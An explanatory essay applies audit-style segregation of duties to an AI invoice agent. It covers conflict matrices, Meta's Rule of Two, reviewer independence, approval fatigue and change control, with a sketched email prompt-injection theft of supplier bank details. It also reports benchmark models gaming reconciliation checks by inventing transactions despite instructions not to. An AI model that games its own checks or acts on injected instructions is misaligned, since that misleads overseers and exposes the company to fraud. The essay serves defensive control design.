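Auditors usually distinguish four duties: authorizing a transaction, recording it, holding the asset, and reconciling the records with the actual assets. In an ordinary payables department, a purchasing manager approves the order, a clerk posts the invoice, the treasurer controls the bank account, and an accountant compares the bank statement with the ledger. If the clerk also controlled the bank account, she could pay herself and record the payment as a purchase. If she also compared the statement with the ledger, nobody else would have a reason to check the payment.

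If the duties are divided, the clerk can commit this fraud only with a colleague's help, and anyone she asks might report her.

The collapse of Barings, a British merchant bank, is the standard example of what can happen when duties are not separated. Nick Leeson ran its subsidiary in Singapore, where he both traded and supervised the office that settled the trades. Settlement staff record trades, pay the exchange and check the firm's records against the exchange's. Leeson put losing trades into an account numbered 88888 and kept it out of most of the reports that went to London. An independent head of settlement would have seen the exchange asking for deposits on trades Leeson was not supposed to hold.

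Administrators took over the Barings parent company on February 26, 1995, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). The official inquiry, the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), put the accumulated loss at £208 million at the end of 1994. The loss reached £827 million by February 27, and closing the remaining positions raised it to £927 million, according to Human Factors 101's *Barings Bank*. About three-quarters of the £827 million arose in the first eight weeks of 1995.

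Lord Eatwell told the House of Lords that the inquiry into Barings' collapse listed a total failure of management as a cause, along with Leeson's trading (Hansard, 1995). Barings' internal auditors had warned in 1994 that Leeson held too much power and recommended that he give up settlement, but he still had that duty when the bank failed. The conflict was visible from his job description months before anyone found the loss. An auditor can likewise report a conflict in an agent's permissions without any evidence that the agent has misused them.

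### Rules a computer can enforce

In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney turned these bookkeeping practices into rules for computer systems. Their paper, *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, gives the example of purchasing, where different people authorize the order, record the arrival of the goods, record the arrival of the invoice and authorize the payment. One person who could do all four might order from a company that doesn't exist and pay it for goods that never arrive.

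In simplified form, their main rules are:

- Users may change important data only through programs that somebody has checked.
- The system keeps a list of which user may run which program on which data.
- Somebody checks that list for conflicting duties.
- Anyone who approves a program, or changes the list for it, may not run it.
- A program that takes in unchecked data must turn it into valid data or reject it, whatever the data contains.

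An emailed invoice is unchecked data, and nobody can certify how the invoice agent would handle every possible email. Under these rules, the agent could not write to the ledger directly, but it could fill in a form for a fixed program, which would post the invoice only if the supplier, order and amount matched existing records.

The ban on both approving and running the same program also applies to the people who work with an agent. An administrator who can write the agent's instructions and also create purchase orders could make the agent pay for an order he created.

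Later work distinguished static from dynamic separation. Both use a set of conflicting roles, *R*, and a number, *n*. Under static separation, no account may hold *n* or more of the roles in *R*. Under dynamic separation, an account may hold them all but may not have *n* or more active in one session. In the most common case, *R* contains two roles and *n* is 2. Another kind of dynamic rule applies to each transaction, so that a clerk may enter some invoices and approve others but never approve one she entered. Small offices need this flexibility because they have too few people to give each duty to a different person.

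A rule that applies only within a session would do little to restrict the invoice agent if every email starts a new session. The agent could change a supplier's bank details in one session and propose a payment in the next. A better dynamic rule would bar an account that has changed a supplier's bank details from proposing the next payment to that supplier. If the agent made five such changes in a month, a clerk would have to handle five payments. Noyan also favored dynamic rules but did not test them. For the invoice agent, though, static separation has little downside, because the agent does not need to edit supplier records.

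NIST's catalog of security controls, *Special Publication 800-53*, covers segregation of duties in control AC-5. The control requires an organization to identify and document the duties that need separating, then define access permissions that keep them apart. In its discussion of the control, NIST says that people who administer access should not also administer audit functions. It warns that conflicts can span several systems, so an organization has to consider all of them together.

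### The conflict matrix for the invoice agent

A conflict matrix is a table of duties that marks the pairs no single party may hold. The invoice agent's six tools form 15 pairs. In the matrix below, "any holder" marks a pair that would worry an auditor no matter who held it. "Agent" marks a pair that is normal for a clerk but risky for an agent, because text can redirect what the agent does.

| | Look up orders and receipts | Edit supplier records | Post invoices | Propose payments | Email suppliers |
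|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Read the mailbox** | No | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| **Look up orders and receipts** | | No | No | No | Agent |
| **Edit supplier records** | | | Any holder | Any holder | Any holder |
| **Post invoices** | | | | Any holder | No |
| **Propose payments** | | | | | No |

The four "any holder" pairs are familiar from audits of people. Someone who can edit supplier records and post invoices can bill the company in the name of an invented supplier. Editing records also conflicts with emailing suppliers, because a company should confirm any new bank account with the supplier, and the confirmation is worthless if whoever changed the account also does the confirming. Posting an invoice conflicts with proposing its payment because the same party would record the debt and start paying it.

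The most serious conflict is between editing bank details and proposing payments. A theft could proceed as follows:

1. A thief emails the invoice mailbox to say that a supplier has changed banks.
2. The agent takes the message as an instruction and replaces the supplier's bank details.
3. The real supplier sends an invoice for $9,900, which matches an order and a goods receipt.
4. The agent posts the invoice and proposes the payment.
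5. The payment goes to the thief automatically, because it is below $10,000.

The purchasing manager who approved the order and the warehouse worker who recorded the delivery both did their jobs honestly. Their work made the invoice look right, but neither saw the bank account. After the thief's email arrived, the money could leave without any employee doing anything. This theft doesn't need a dishonest employee, so it avoids the obstacle that ordinary segregation of duties creates by making a dishonest employee find an accomplice.

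The treasurer's release is a weaker safeguard for larger payments than it seems. She would see a genuine invoice for goods the company received. Unless the payment screen flags the recent change of bank account, she would have little reason to refuse.

Removing the editing tool and the permission behind it eliminates four of the nine conflicts in the matrix. Three of the other five come from reading strangers' emails while having access to another tool. This is hard to avoid in an agent that processes emailed invoices, so the company has to limit what the agent can do with those tools. Posting and proposing can stay together if the accounting system itself requires a matching order and goods receipt, since other people create both. If the agent decides whether they match, those people's work provides much less protection.

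### Conflicts that one account or one system hides

The company might try to resolve the worst conflict by splitting the agent in two, with one agent to edit supplier records and another to propose payments. If both use the same service account, the accounting system still doesn't separate the duties, because it checks the account's permissions and the account can do both. If each agent has only the tools for its own task, the duties are separated only in the tool settings.

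At a minimum, the two agents need separate accounts, and the system has to reject each one's attempts to do the other's job. Separate accounts still don't make the second agent an independent check on the first.

The opposite problem arises when one agent has accounts in several systems. Suppose the invoice company used three systems instead of one:

| System | How the agent logs in | What it can do there | Conflict within that system |
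|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier database | Service account | Edit bank details | None |
| Accounting system | A different service account | Post invoices | None |
| Payment platform | API key | Propose payments | None |

Each system's own conflict report would show no conflicts, but the agent would hold three of the "any holder" conflicts. Software that compares accounts by name would miss them too, because the names differ and the API key may have no account name. The auditor can find them by using the list of agents to gather each agent's accounts and keys, translating the entitlements into duties, and applying the matrix to each agent's combined duties.

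The same calculation should include the people who can direct an agent. A clerk who edits supplier records and can tell the agent to propose a payment holds both duties in practice.

### What separation protects against when nobody wants to steal

The simplest reason to separate an agent's duties is to catch errors. Suppose the agent misreads 0.5% of invoices, or 20 a month. If an independent checker misses one error in ten, two a month get through. If the agent instead checks its postings against its own reading of the invoices, it may repeat its mistakes and let most of the 20 through. The checker has to start from something the agent did not produce, such as the original invoice or the warehouse's count.

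Separating duties also makes it harder for an outsider to succeed by manipulating the agent. A dishonest employee who asks a colleague for help risks her job, but an outsider can send the agent hundreds of emails at almost no risk. Suppose each email had a 1% chance of redirecting the agent, and the attempts were independent. Then 300 emails would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If a separate clerk stopped nine out of ten false changes, the chance of at least one getting through would fall to about 26%. These rates are invented, and a real clerk would probably become suspicious well before the 300th attempt. Even with two parties, the company should investigate repeated attempts and not just block them.

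A less obvious danger is that an agent may alter its work to pass its own check. Penrose Labs, a New York team of AI researchers, observed this in 2025 with AccountingBench, a test in which language models closed the books of a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue. Closing the books means recording a month's transactions and reconciling the balances. The test used a year of data from the company's payment, card, payroll and banking services, according to the announcement on frontpage, a copy of the technology forum Hacker News.

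In a longer discussion on frontpage, team members said the models could query the data, run code and build their own tools. The models had the company's chart of accounts and eight months of past transactions to follow as examples. The researchers cleared each model's working memory every month, but the model could still look up its earlier decisions. Reconciliation checks compared the ledger with outside statements, allowing for transactions that had not yet cleared.

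After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of those a human accountant had calculated, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025). Later they diverged by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. These figures may overstate the models' accuracy, because Penrose ran each experiment three times and charted the run with the highest final accuracy.

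Part of the decline came from ordinary mistakes, such as putting some transactions in the wrong category and recording others before working out what the data meant. But the models also got past the reconciliation checks by inventing transactions or adding unrelated ones until the totals agreed. In one log, an agent having trouble with sign errors searched for an old transaction that would make up the difference. The researchers had explicitly told the models not to game the checks. A team member wrote on frontpage that the instruction reduced this behavior at first, but that models eventually stopped following it.

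Penrose argued that a human accountant would never do this. A commenter on the forum replied that bookkeepers very often create entries to make the books balance, and another noted that these are called plug entries. The commenters have a point, and it strengthens the case for separation, because someone under pressure to finish may force a reconciliation even with no money to gain. Companies already address this by giving the reconciliation to somebody else.

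AccountingBench tested models from mid-2025, including Claude 4 and Grok 4, and no run with 2026 models appears to have been published. The closest newer evidence comes from a different test, APEX-Accounting, which has 160 tasks at ten simulated companies. Kern, Bennett and colleagues describe it in a July 2026 post, *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting*. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* reports that Claude Fable 5 met 56.4% of the grading criteria on a typical attempt, Muse Spark 1.1 met 52.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol met 51.5%. Mercor considers it more important that the models rarely succeed consistently. These scores show that newer models still make many accounting mistakes, but not whether they still force reconciliations.

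The invoice agent could do something similar while posting. Suppose a supplier bills for 12 machines but the warehouse has received only 10. The accounting system rejects the invoice, so the agent posts it against another of the supplier's open orders that has enough left to cover the invoice. The match then passes, and the company pays for two machines it has not received. Limiting the agent to open orders would not prevent this. The auditor could look for it by comparing the order number printed on each invoice with the one in the ledger.

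The company should also give the agent no part in the monthly bank reconciliation. The accountant should get the statement directly from the bank, and the agent's account should not have permission to post correcting entries. If a program does the comparison, the agent should not be able to change the program's rules or input.

### Conflict rules written for agents

Because an agent may act on what it reads, the traditional matrix is wrong to treat reading as harmless. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, warned against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. With all three, an attacker can hide instructions in the untrusted content that tell the agent to send out the private data.

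Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), the rule that Parkinson and colleagues used in their main example, built on this idea and on a similar policy for Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data;
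- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" means altering something in a system, such as a bank account number. This makes Meta's rule wider than Willison's, which is about stolen data. If a task needs all three properties in a single session, Meta says the agent should not operate autonomously and needs supervision, through a person or another reliable means of validation. In the notation for dynamic separation, *R* contains three properties and *n* is 3.

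Reading the invoice mailbox gives the agent A and, because the messages may be confidential, B. Posting, editing and proposing payments give it B and C. Emailing suppliers gives it C. The agent as a whole therefore breaks both rules, but the rules and the traditional matrix disagree about particular pairs of tools:

| Tools held together | Traditional conflict? | Willison's three? | Meta's three? |
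|---|---|---|---|
| Edit supplier records and propose payments | Yes | No | No |
| Post invoices and propose payments | Yes | No | No |
| Read the mailbox and post invoices | No | No | Yes |
| Read the mailbox and email suppliers | No | Yes | Yes |

The first row shows a serious gap in Meta's rule. An agent that never read untrusted text could edit bank details and propose payments without breaking the rule, yet a bad instruction from one employee could make it send money to the wrong account. An auditor needs to apply both the rule and the traditional matrix, because the matrix alone would pass an agent that posts whatever a stranger emails to it.

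Meta describes ways to remove each property, and each has a drawback for the invoice company. To remove A, the company would let the agent read only trustworthy material. Meta gives the example of filtering an internal coding agent's data sources by author. Accepting invoices only from registered suppliers would help, but a supplier could be dishonest or a thief could have taken over its mailbox. To remove B, the company could have the agent read invoices in an isolated environment, with no access to the accounting system. The agent could then extract data but not look up an order. To remove C, the company could have the agent prepare each posting and payment for a person to approve.

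Splitting the work between sessions is more promising. In one session, an agent would open the email and produce a record with only five fields: supplier number, order number, invoice number, date and amount. A separate session, with nothing in its working memory, would receive that record and use the accounting system. A fixed program between them would reject anything that did not fit the fields, such as words in the amount field, so small print about a new bank account would not reach the second session. A thief could still influence the five values, so the match with the order and receipt would still be necessary.

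This design fails if the sessions share more than those fields. A "comments" field would let the thief's text through, and so would a note that the first session saves in the supplier's record and the second later reads. The sessions also need separate accounts, and the first session's account should have access only to the mailbox. The auditor can put a harmless instruction into a test invoice and check whether any part of it reaches the second session.

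### Criticism of the Rule of Two

A diagram reproduced in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) labels any combination of two of its three properties "Safe" and the combination of all three "Danger". Willison objected that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Meta's team replied that the remaining property, B, covers any sensitive system as well as private data, so an agent without B could change only things that don't matter much. That answers the objection, but it makes the result depend on what a company calls sensitive. An auditor should treat any system that feeds the financial statements as sensitive, even if everything in it is public.

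Evoke Security (2025), a security company, criticized the option of asking a person to confirm an agent's actions, arguing that it shifts the burden to users, an approach the company considers a known failure. Meta had already acknowledged that a user might confirm a warning without reading it, and had described the rule as a supplement to least privilege. Meta also said the rule does not protect against agents' own mistakes or excessive permissions. An agent could therefore follow the rule and still invent transactions to balance the books.

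Meta also concedes that the rule will be hard to apply to some agents, such as those running in the background, where human approval is disruptive or ineffective. For example, a clerk who spent one minute approving each of the invoice agent's 4,000 monthly invoices would need about 67 hours a month and might still miss a changed bank account.

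## Choosing who approves an agent's actions

Dividing duties lets a second party stop a bad payment, but only if that party would notice the problem. The invoice company could assign approval to a clerk, fixed rules in its payment system, a second copy of the agent's model, or a different model. Any of these can leave an approval in the log, so that record alone is weak evidence that the payment was checked properly.

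### What makes a second approver useful

An approver needs four things:

- **Independence:** it should not tend to make the agent's mistakes, and it should work from the supplier's invoice rather than the agent's summary.
- **Competence:** it has to be able to tell a wrong invoice from a right one.
- **Information:** it has to see what the action will change, and any recent change to the supplier's bank account.
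- **Power to refuse:** the payment has to wait for an answer, and a refusal has to stop it. A clerk whose manager complains about every delayed invoice has this power only on paper.

Suppose the agent gets 2% of its 4,000 monthly invoices wrong, or 80, counting bad decisions as well as misread figures. If an independent reviewer misses 10% of those errors, eight pass. If a reviewer with similar blind spots misses 60%, 48 pass. All these rates are assumptions, but the calculation works with any others:

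errors that pass = invoices × agent's error rate × share of the agent's errors that the reviewer misses

That last share can be high even if the reviewer is nearly always right. A reviewer that approved all 3,920 correct invoices and missed 48 of the 80 wrong ones would be right 98.8% of the time. Approving every invoice unread would be right 98% of the time. An auditor should therefore check how many known errors a reviewer caught rather than its overall accuracy.

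Adding reviewers helps only if they catch different errors. If the first reviewer missed eight errors and an independent second reviewer missed 10% of those, about one would get through. But if the first missed 48 and the second missed 90% of those because both overlooked the same kinds of errors, about 43 would get through.

### Four approvers for the invoice agent

| | Person | Fixed rules in the payment system | Another instance of the same model | A different model |
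|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it independent? | Yes, if she works from the original documents | Yes, if the agent cannot change the rules or the data they use | Barely, since it has the same training | Partly |
| Is it competent? | Yes, especially on unusual cases, while her attention lasts | Only for problems somebody foresaw | About as competent as the agent | It depends on the model |
| Can text in an invoice mislead it? | Yes, through deception | Not normally | Yes, and probably the same text | Yes, though perhaps different text |
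| Can it check 4,000 invoices a month? | At one minute each, in 67 hours | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can it refuse? | Yes, if the payment waits for her | Yes | Only if the payment system enforces its answer | Only if the payment system enforces its answer |

Fixed rules should decide as many cases as possible. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a sensible order in which rules that forbid an action apply first, then rules that allow low-risk actions, and a person decides the rest. The sorting depends on whether anyone can undo the action and how much damage it could do. The invoice company's system might reject any payment to an account that differs from the supplier's record, release small payments that match an order and a goods receipt, and hold everything else for a clerk.

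*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) found that enforcement outside the model worked far better than instructing the model to seek approval, but the outside enforcement also refused about 11% of legitimate tasks. If the company's rules wrongly held 11% of the 3,920 correct invoices, clerks would have 431 more to check each month, which would take about 36 hours at five minutes each.

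Fixed rules also can't settle questions nobody anticipated, such as whether a purchasing manager agreed to a freight surcharge by phone. The company has to choose either a person or a model to decide these.

### Whether language models make the same mistakes

A layout that confuses the invoice agent will probably confuse another instance of its model. KPMG warns that when agents share a model, one flaw can affect all of them at once. It also suggests asking whether an agent that coordinates others can choose which model each one uses. If it can, the company may think the two jobs run on different models when they run on the same one.

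Having a different model approve an agent's actions helps less than one might expect, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

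Their 60% is how often two models agree when both are wrong, which is different from the 60% of the agent's errors that a reviewer was assumed to miss above. Suppose a reviewing model is wrong on half of the invoice agent's 80 errors. If the company asks it only to approve or refuse, those 40 errors pass. If it reads the invoice itself and enters the supplier number, order number and amount, a program can compare its entries with the agent's. If the two models give the same wrong answer in 60% of the 40 cases, 24 errors pass and the other 16 appear as disagreements. Having a second model redo the work is therefore better than having it approve the agent's answer.

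Newer research is mixed. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct models were often outvoted.

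*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found much less overlap in errors when Gemini-3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 judged work against written criteria. On average, they shared 16.1% of their errors on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. Some models were stricter than others, and GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions in the coding tasks as requirements.

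These results are compatible because they measure different things. A multiple-choice question may have one plausible wrong answer that every model picks, while judging work against criteria leaves more room for models to differ in strictness. Reviewing invoices probably involves both problems, since two models may misread the same ambiguous date yet disagree about whether a small price difference matters.

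*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared the two kinds of second reviewer on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that had written the material, each in a fresh session, found 42.7% of the errors. One such review plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. A lightweight model from another developer did no better than the original model. The original model scored worst when it reviewed its work a second time in the same session.

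The evidence is weak in places. Song worked alone, could not verify the records of the same-model reviews, and scored all the reviews automatically. In the first run, 20 of the 30 same-model reviews were in English, but the scoring program looked partly for Korean keywords, so it may have scored them too low. Still, GPT-5.4 found less than 40% of the planted errors in an average review, so an assumed miss rate of 60% is plausible. A reviewer would probably do better on invoices, which are more uniform than software, but the company should plant errors of its own and count how many the reviewer catches.

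### A manager agent in Anthropic's shop

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tried having one agent supervise another in a small shop at its office. *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which an agent called Claudius ran the shop and another, Seymour Cash, acted as its manager. Both used the same underlying model. Seymour Cash set sales targets and decided on Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently. It denied more than 100 requests but approved about eight times as many.

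Some of those approvals may have been right, but the overall results were not encouraging. After the manager arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the entire revenue from a sale. Anthropic concluded that the manager shared many of Claudius's blind spots and that the shop may have started making money despite the manager. In one case, both agents were ready to agree on a fixed price for onions to be bought months later, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

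Anthropic also gave Claudius newer models, better tools and new instructions, and staff were trying to trick it, so this was not a controlled experiment. Anthropic suspects that many of the agents' problems came from their training to be helpful. A manager agent built on another developer's model might have had the same weakness, so we can't tell from this result how much of the leniency came from the agents sharing a model.

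Procedures helped more than the manager did. Anthropic made Claudius check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them. It also gave Claudius no access to payments, so every purchase had to involve a person.

Claudius also mistook a vote on the manager's name for an election and announced that an employee had become the chief executive. If an agent could decide who has authority to approve its work, an outsider might persuade it that he has that authority. The payment system should therefore check the approver's identity itself and not rely on the agent's report of an approval.

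### How people approve when requests are many

A human approver doesn't share the model's blind spots but has limited attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who have to approve many actions stop paying close attention to them. This happened with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which by default asked users before running commands or changing files.

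According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests. Most are probably for safe commands, so a careful user would approve nearly all of them too. A better test is whether people notice a dangerous one. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

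If a clerk caught the invoice agent's errors at the testers' average rate, 69 of the 80 errors would get through. At the rate for long sessions, 76 would. A reviewer with similar blind spots would miss only 48, so a tired person may be a weaker check than another instance of the same model.

Anthropic's automatic reviewer, a model that checks each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The testers had refused only six of the 116 it missed. They were independent of the software, but they noticed so little that using both reviewers together would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

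Anthropic ran this comparison on its own product and used it to justify removing most of the requests. The testers also worked in an artificial setting, with nothing of their own at risk. A payables clerk who knows the suppliers might do much better, particularly with invoices that look odd to her. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Besides fatigue, unclear requests can lead people to approve things they shouldn't. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had automatic approval turned on. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to "update supplier 40817" has the same fault. The clerk needs to see that approving it would replace the supplier's bank account, and how much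 the company is about to pay into the new one.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep work moving rather than growing trust. So 500 consecutive payment approvals by the treasurer would not be a good reason to raise the $10,000 limit.

People can make careless decisions even when they have few requests to review. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who decided on every action still approved 40% of the actions that went beyond the task. About a third of these participants let the agent read recent bank transactions it did not need.

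### Thresholds and batches

A company can reduce the number of requests by requiring approval only for invoices above a set amount. If 200 of the 4,000 monthly invoices exceed $10,000 and the treasurer spends three minutes on each of those, the reviews take ten hours a month. If lowering the threshold to $5,000 raised the number to 600, they would take 30 hours.

If errors are equally common at every payment size, the treasurer would see only four of the agent's 80 errors at the higher threshold and 12 at the lower one. An amount threshold limits the loss from a single payment but leaves most errors to other controls. The company could catch more errors in the same ten hours by also selecting payments for other reasons, such as a new bank account, a first payment to a supplier or a mismatch with the goods receipt. If half of the agent's errors fell among 200 invoices chosen this way, the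 reviewer could catch up to 40.

Standing rules reduce the reviewer's load only if they allow or forbid an action outright. Yan had a second group set rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. The rules cut the average number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but this group blocked only about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with about 60% in the group that decided everything individually. Participants had approved most of the actions that got through. The comparison was not fully random because some later recruits could join only the rules group, but it is still a reason to be cautious about policies that send every difficult case to a person. For the invoice agent, a rule that it may never change bank details is more useful than a rule that it must ask first.

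Batching groups many payments into one approval request. The invoice agent proposes about 133 payments a day, so a single daily batch would replace 133 decisions with one. But if the approver spent ten minutes on the batch, each payment would get less than five seconds. With a 2% error rate, about 93% of the daily batches would contain at least one error. An approver who could only approve or refuse the whole batch would usually have to approve an incorrect payment or delay about 130 correct ones.

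The approver should be able to remove individual payments from a batch and release the rest. The screen should list payments with changed bank accounts or unusual amounts first. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that some systems let the approver edit an action before approving it, and that others ask for one decision on an entire plan. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. Users may review plans more carefully, or plans may need more correction.

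### What an approval covers

Whoever approves the agent's work, two old rules still apply: an approval covers exactly what the approver saw, and it works only once.

Suppose the treasurer approves a payment of $14,000 on Monday and someone changes the supplier's bank account on Tuesday. If the system attached her approval only to the invoice number, the money would go to an account she never saw. A safer system would work like this:

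1. It shows her the supplier, bank account, amount and invoice number.
2. When she approves, it calculates a fingerprint from those details, a short code that would change if any of them did. It stores the fingerprint with her name and an expiry time.
3. Just before paying, it calculates the fingerprint again. If the codes differ, it cancels the approval and asks her again.
4. When it sends the payment, it marks the approval as used.

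The last step matters because agents often retry when something seems to have failed. If the bank makes the payment but its confirmation gets lost, the agent may submit it again. The second payment would not go through because the approval had already been used. If the first payment did fail, the company can confirm that with the bank and approve a new attempt.

The fingerprint won't detect changes outside the payment. For example, the company might have returned the goods on Tuesday, while the account and amount stayed the same. *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software* (Yu, Rabhi and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking authorization again when a delegated or delayed action runs, because circumstances may have changed. For an invoice, this means repeating the match with the order and goods receipt just before payment.

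European payment rules link a payer's authentication code to the amount and the payee, so changing either invalidates the code. For a batch of payments, the rule quoted by the European Banking Authority links the code to the total and to the specific payees. Including the payees matters because someone could redirect one payment without changing the total. The invoice company should also link its approvals to each bank account, since a thief may change the account but leave the supplier's name as it was.

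Some tools let the approver allow an action for the rest of a session or longer. This amounts to a new permission, because it covers actions the approver has not seen. The company should give that permission an expiry date and include it in the next access review.

An auditor can check both rules in a test system by approving a payment and then changing one digit of the bank account number, which should stop the payment. The auditor can then approve another payment, let it go through, and submit it again under the same approval, which should also fail.

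## Controlling changes to an agent

Besides approving individual payments, a company approves the agent itself before it starts work. That approval covers the tested version and loses its value if a different version is running. For ordinary software, companies use change control to keep the tested and running versions the same. This is harder with an agent because more of its parts can change, and some of them belong to other companies.

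### How ordinary change control works

Suppose the invoice company's accounting system rejects any invoice above the amount on the order, and the company wants it to accept differences of up to 2%. The change would go through five steps:

1. **Request.** The head of accounts payable explains why she wants the change, and a manager authorizes it before a developer starts work.
2. **Test.** The developer changes a copy of the program in a test environment and runs sample invoices through it. Some of them should fail, such as one that is 3% too high.
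3. **Approval.** Someone other than the developer reviews the results and approves the change.
4. **Release.** A third person moves the approved version into production, meaning the live system. The developer has no access to production.
5. **Record.** A ticket links the version in production to the request, the test results and the approver.

GAO also expects organizations to analyze how each change affects security and privacy before releasing it. Emergency fixes can skip the normal sequence, but they should go through the same review, testing and approval shortly afterwards. GAO warns that such fixes often require much broader access than usual, so someone should promptly review how that access was used.

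An auditor should start from the production system's own list of changes and look for the approval behind each one, as when checking the list of agents. Starting from the tickets would miss any change made without a ticket. If the system keeps no reliable list, software can calculate a fingerprint of the program in production, like the fingerprint of an approved payment, and compare it with the fingerprint of the approved version.

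### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. In August 2012 a faulty release cost it more than $460 million, although its software was entirely conventional. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the sequence:

- **2003:** Knight stopped using Power Peg, a function in the software that sent orders to the market, but left its code on the servers.
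- **2005:** Knight moved the code that counted completed shares and told Power Peg when to stop. Nobody retested Power Peg.
- **July 27, 2012:** Knight began copying new code to the eight servers in stages. The new code reused a marker on orders that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and no second technician checked the work.
- **August 1, 8:01 a.m.:** An internal system began sending emails that mentioned an error, "Power Peg disabled". Staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.
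- **After the market opened:** Seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the marker activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because nothing told it to stop.
- **During the next 45 minutes:** Staff looked for the fault while the system kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven correct servers, which then started running Power Peg too.

The system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight eventually lost about $10 million for each minute the system ran. According to the SEC (2013) press release, Knight also paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, without admitting or denying the findings.

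The SEC thought a written procedure requiring a simple double-check of the release could have revealed the missed server and prevented the event. Retesting Power Peg in 2005 could also have exposed the fault. Better limits would have reduced the loss. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders.

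The failed repair is relevant to agents too, because restoring an earlier version is safe only if it still works with the rest of the system. If the invoice company restored the agent's old instructions but kept a tool added since then, the agent would be running with a combination of instructions and tools that nobody had tested.

### What can change an agent's behavior

Change control for conventional software mainly covers the code. De Boer (2026) argues in *When AI agents interact with each other* that an agent's instructions, the logic that coordinates several agents, and updates to the model all need formal change control too. De Boer, a partner at the accounting firm PwC, gives the example of an agent that helps with regulatory reports. If someone changes its instructions from including everything potentially material to writing concisely, the agent may start leaving out borderline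 disclosures, even though the edit changes no code and looks like a matter of style.

Auditors treat program changes differently from data changes. A program change alters the rules a system applies to many transactions, so it goes through the five steps. A data change alters a record the system works on, such as a supplier's phone number, and the controls in the business process cover it. Some changes to an agent don't fit neatly into either category.

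| What changes | Who can change it | Would the company notice? | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier, or the administrator who selects the version | Yes, if the settings name an exact version; perhaps not if they name only a model family | Program change |
| System instructions | Anyone who can edit the agent's configuration | Only if the system records each edit | Program change |
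| Tool definitions | A developer, or an outside vendor that provides the tool | Usually for its own tools, often not for a vendor's | Program change |
| Permissions | A system administrator | Yes, if someone reads the access log or gets an alert | Neither; an access change, but one that calls for a new test |
| Stored memory | The agent, and indirectly anyone whose text it reads | Rarely | Data change if it stores facts, program change if it stores rules |
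| Retrieved documents | Anyone who can edit them | Rarely | Program change if the agent should follow them, otherwise data change |
| Settings at the model's supplier | The supplier | Yes, if requests start to fail; otherwise only from the results | Program change, though the company did not choose it |

Tool definitions, which describe what each tool does and what details the model should supply, are easy to overlook. Suppose a developer changes the editing tool's definition from "corrects suppliers' phone numbers" to "updates supplier details". The agent may start using the tool to edit bank accounts, even though its permissions and the tool's code haven't changed.

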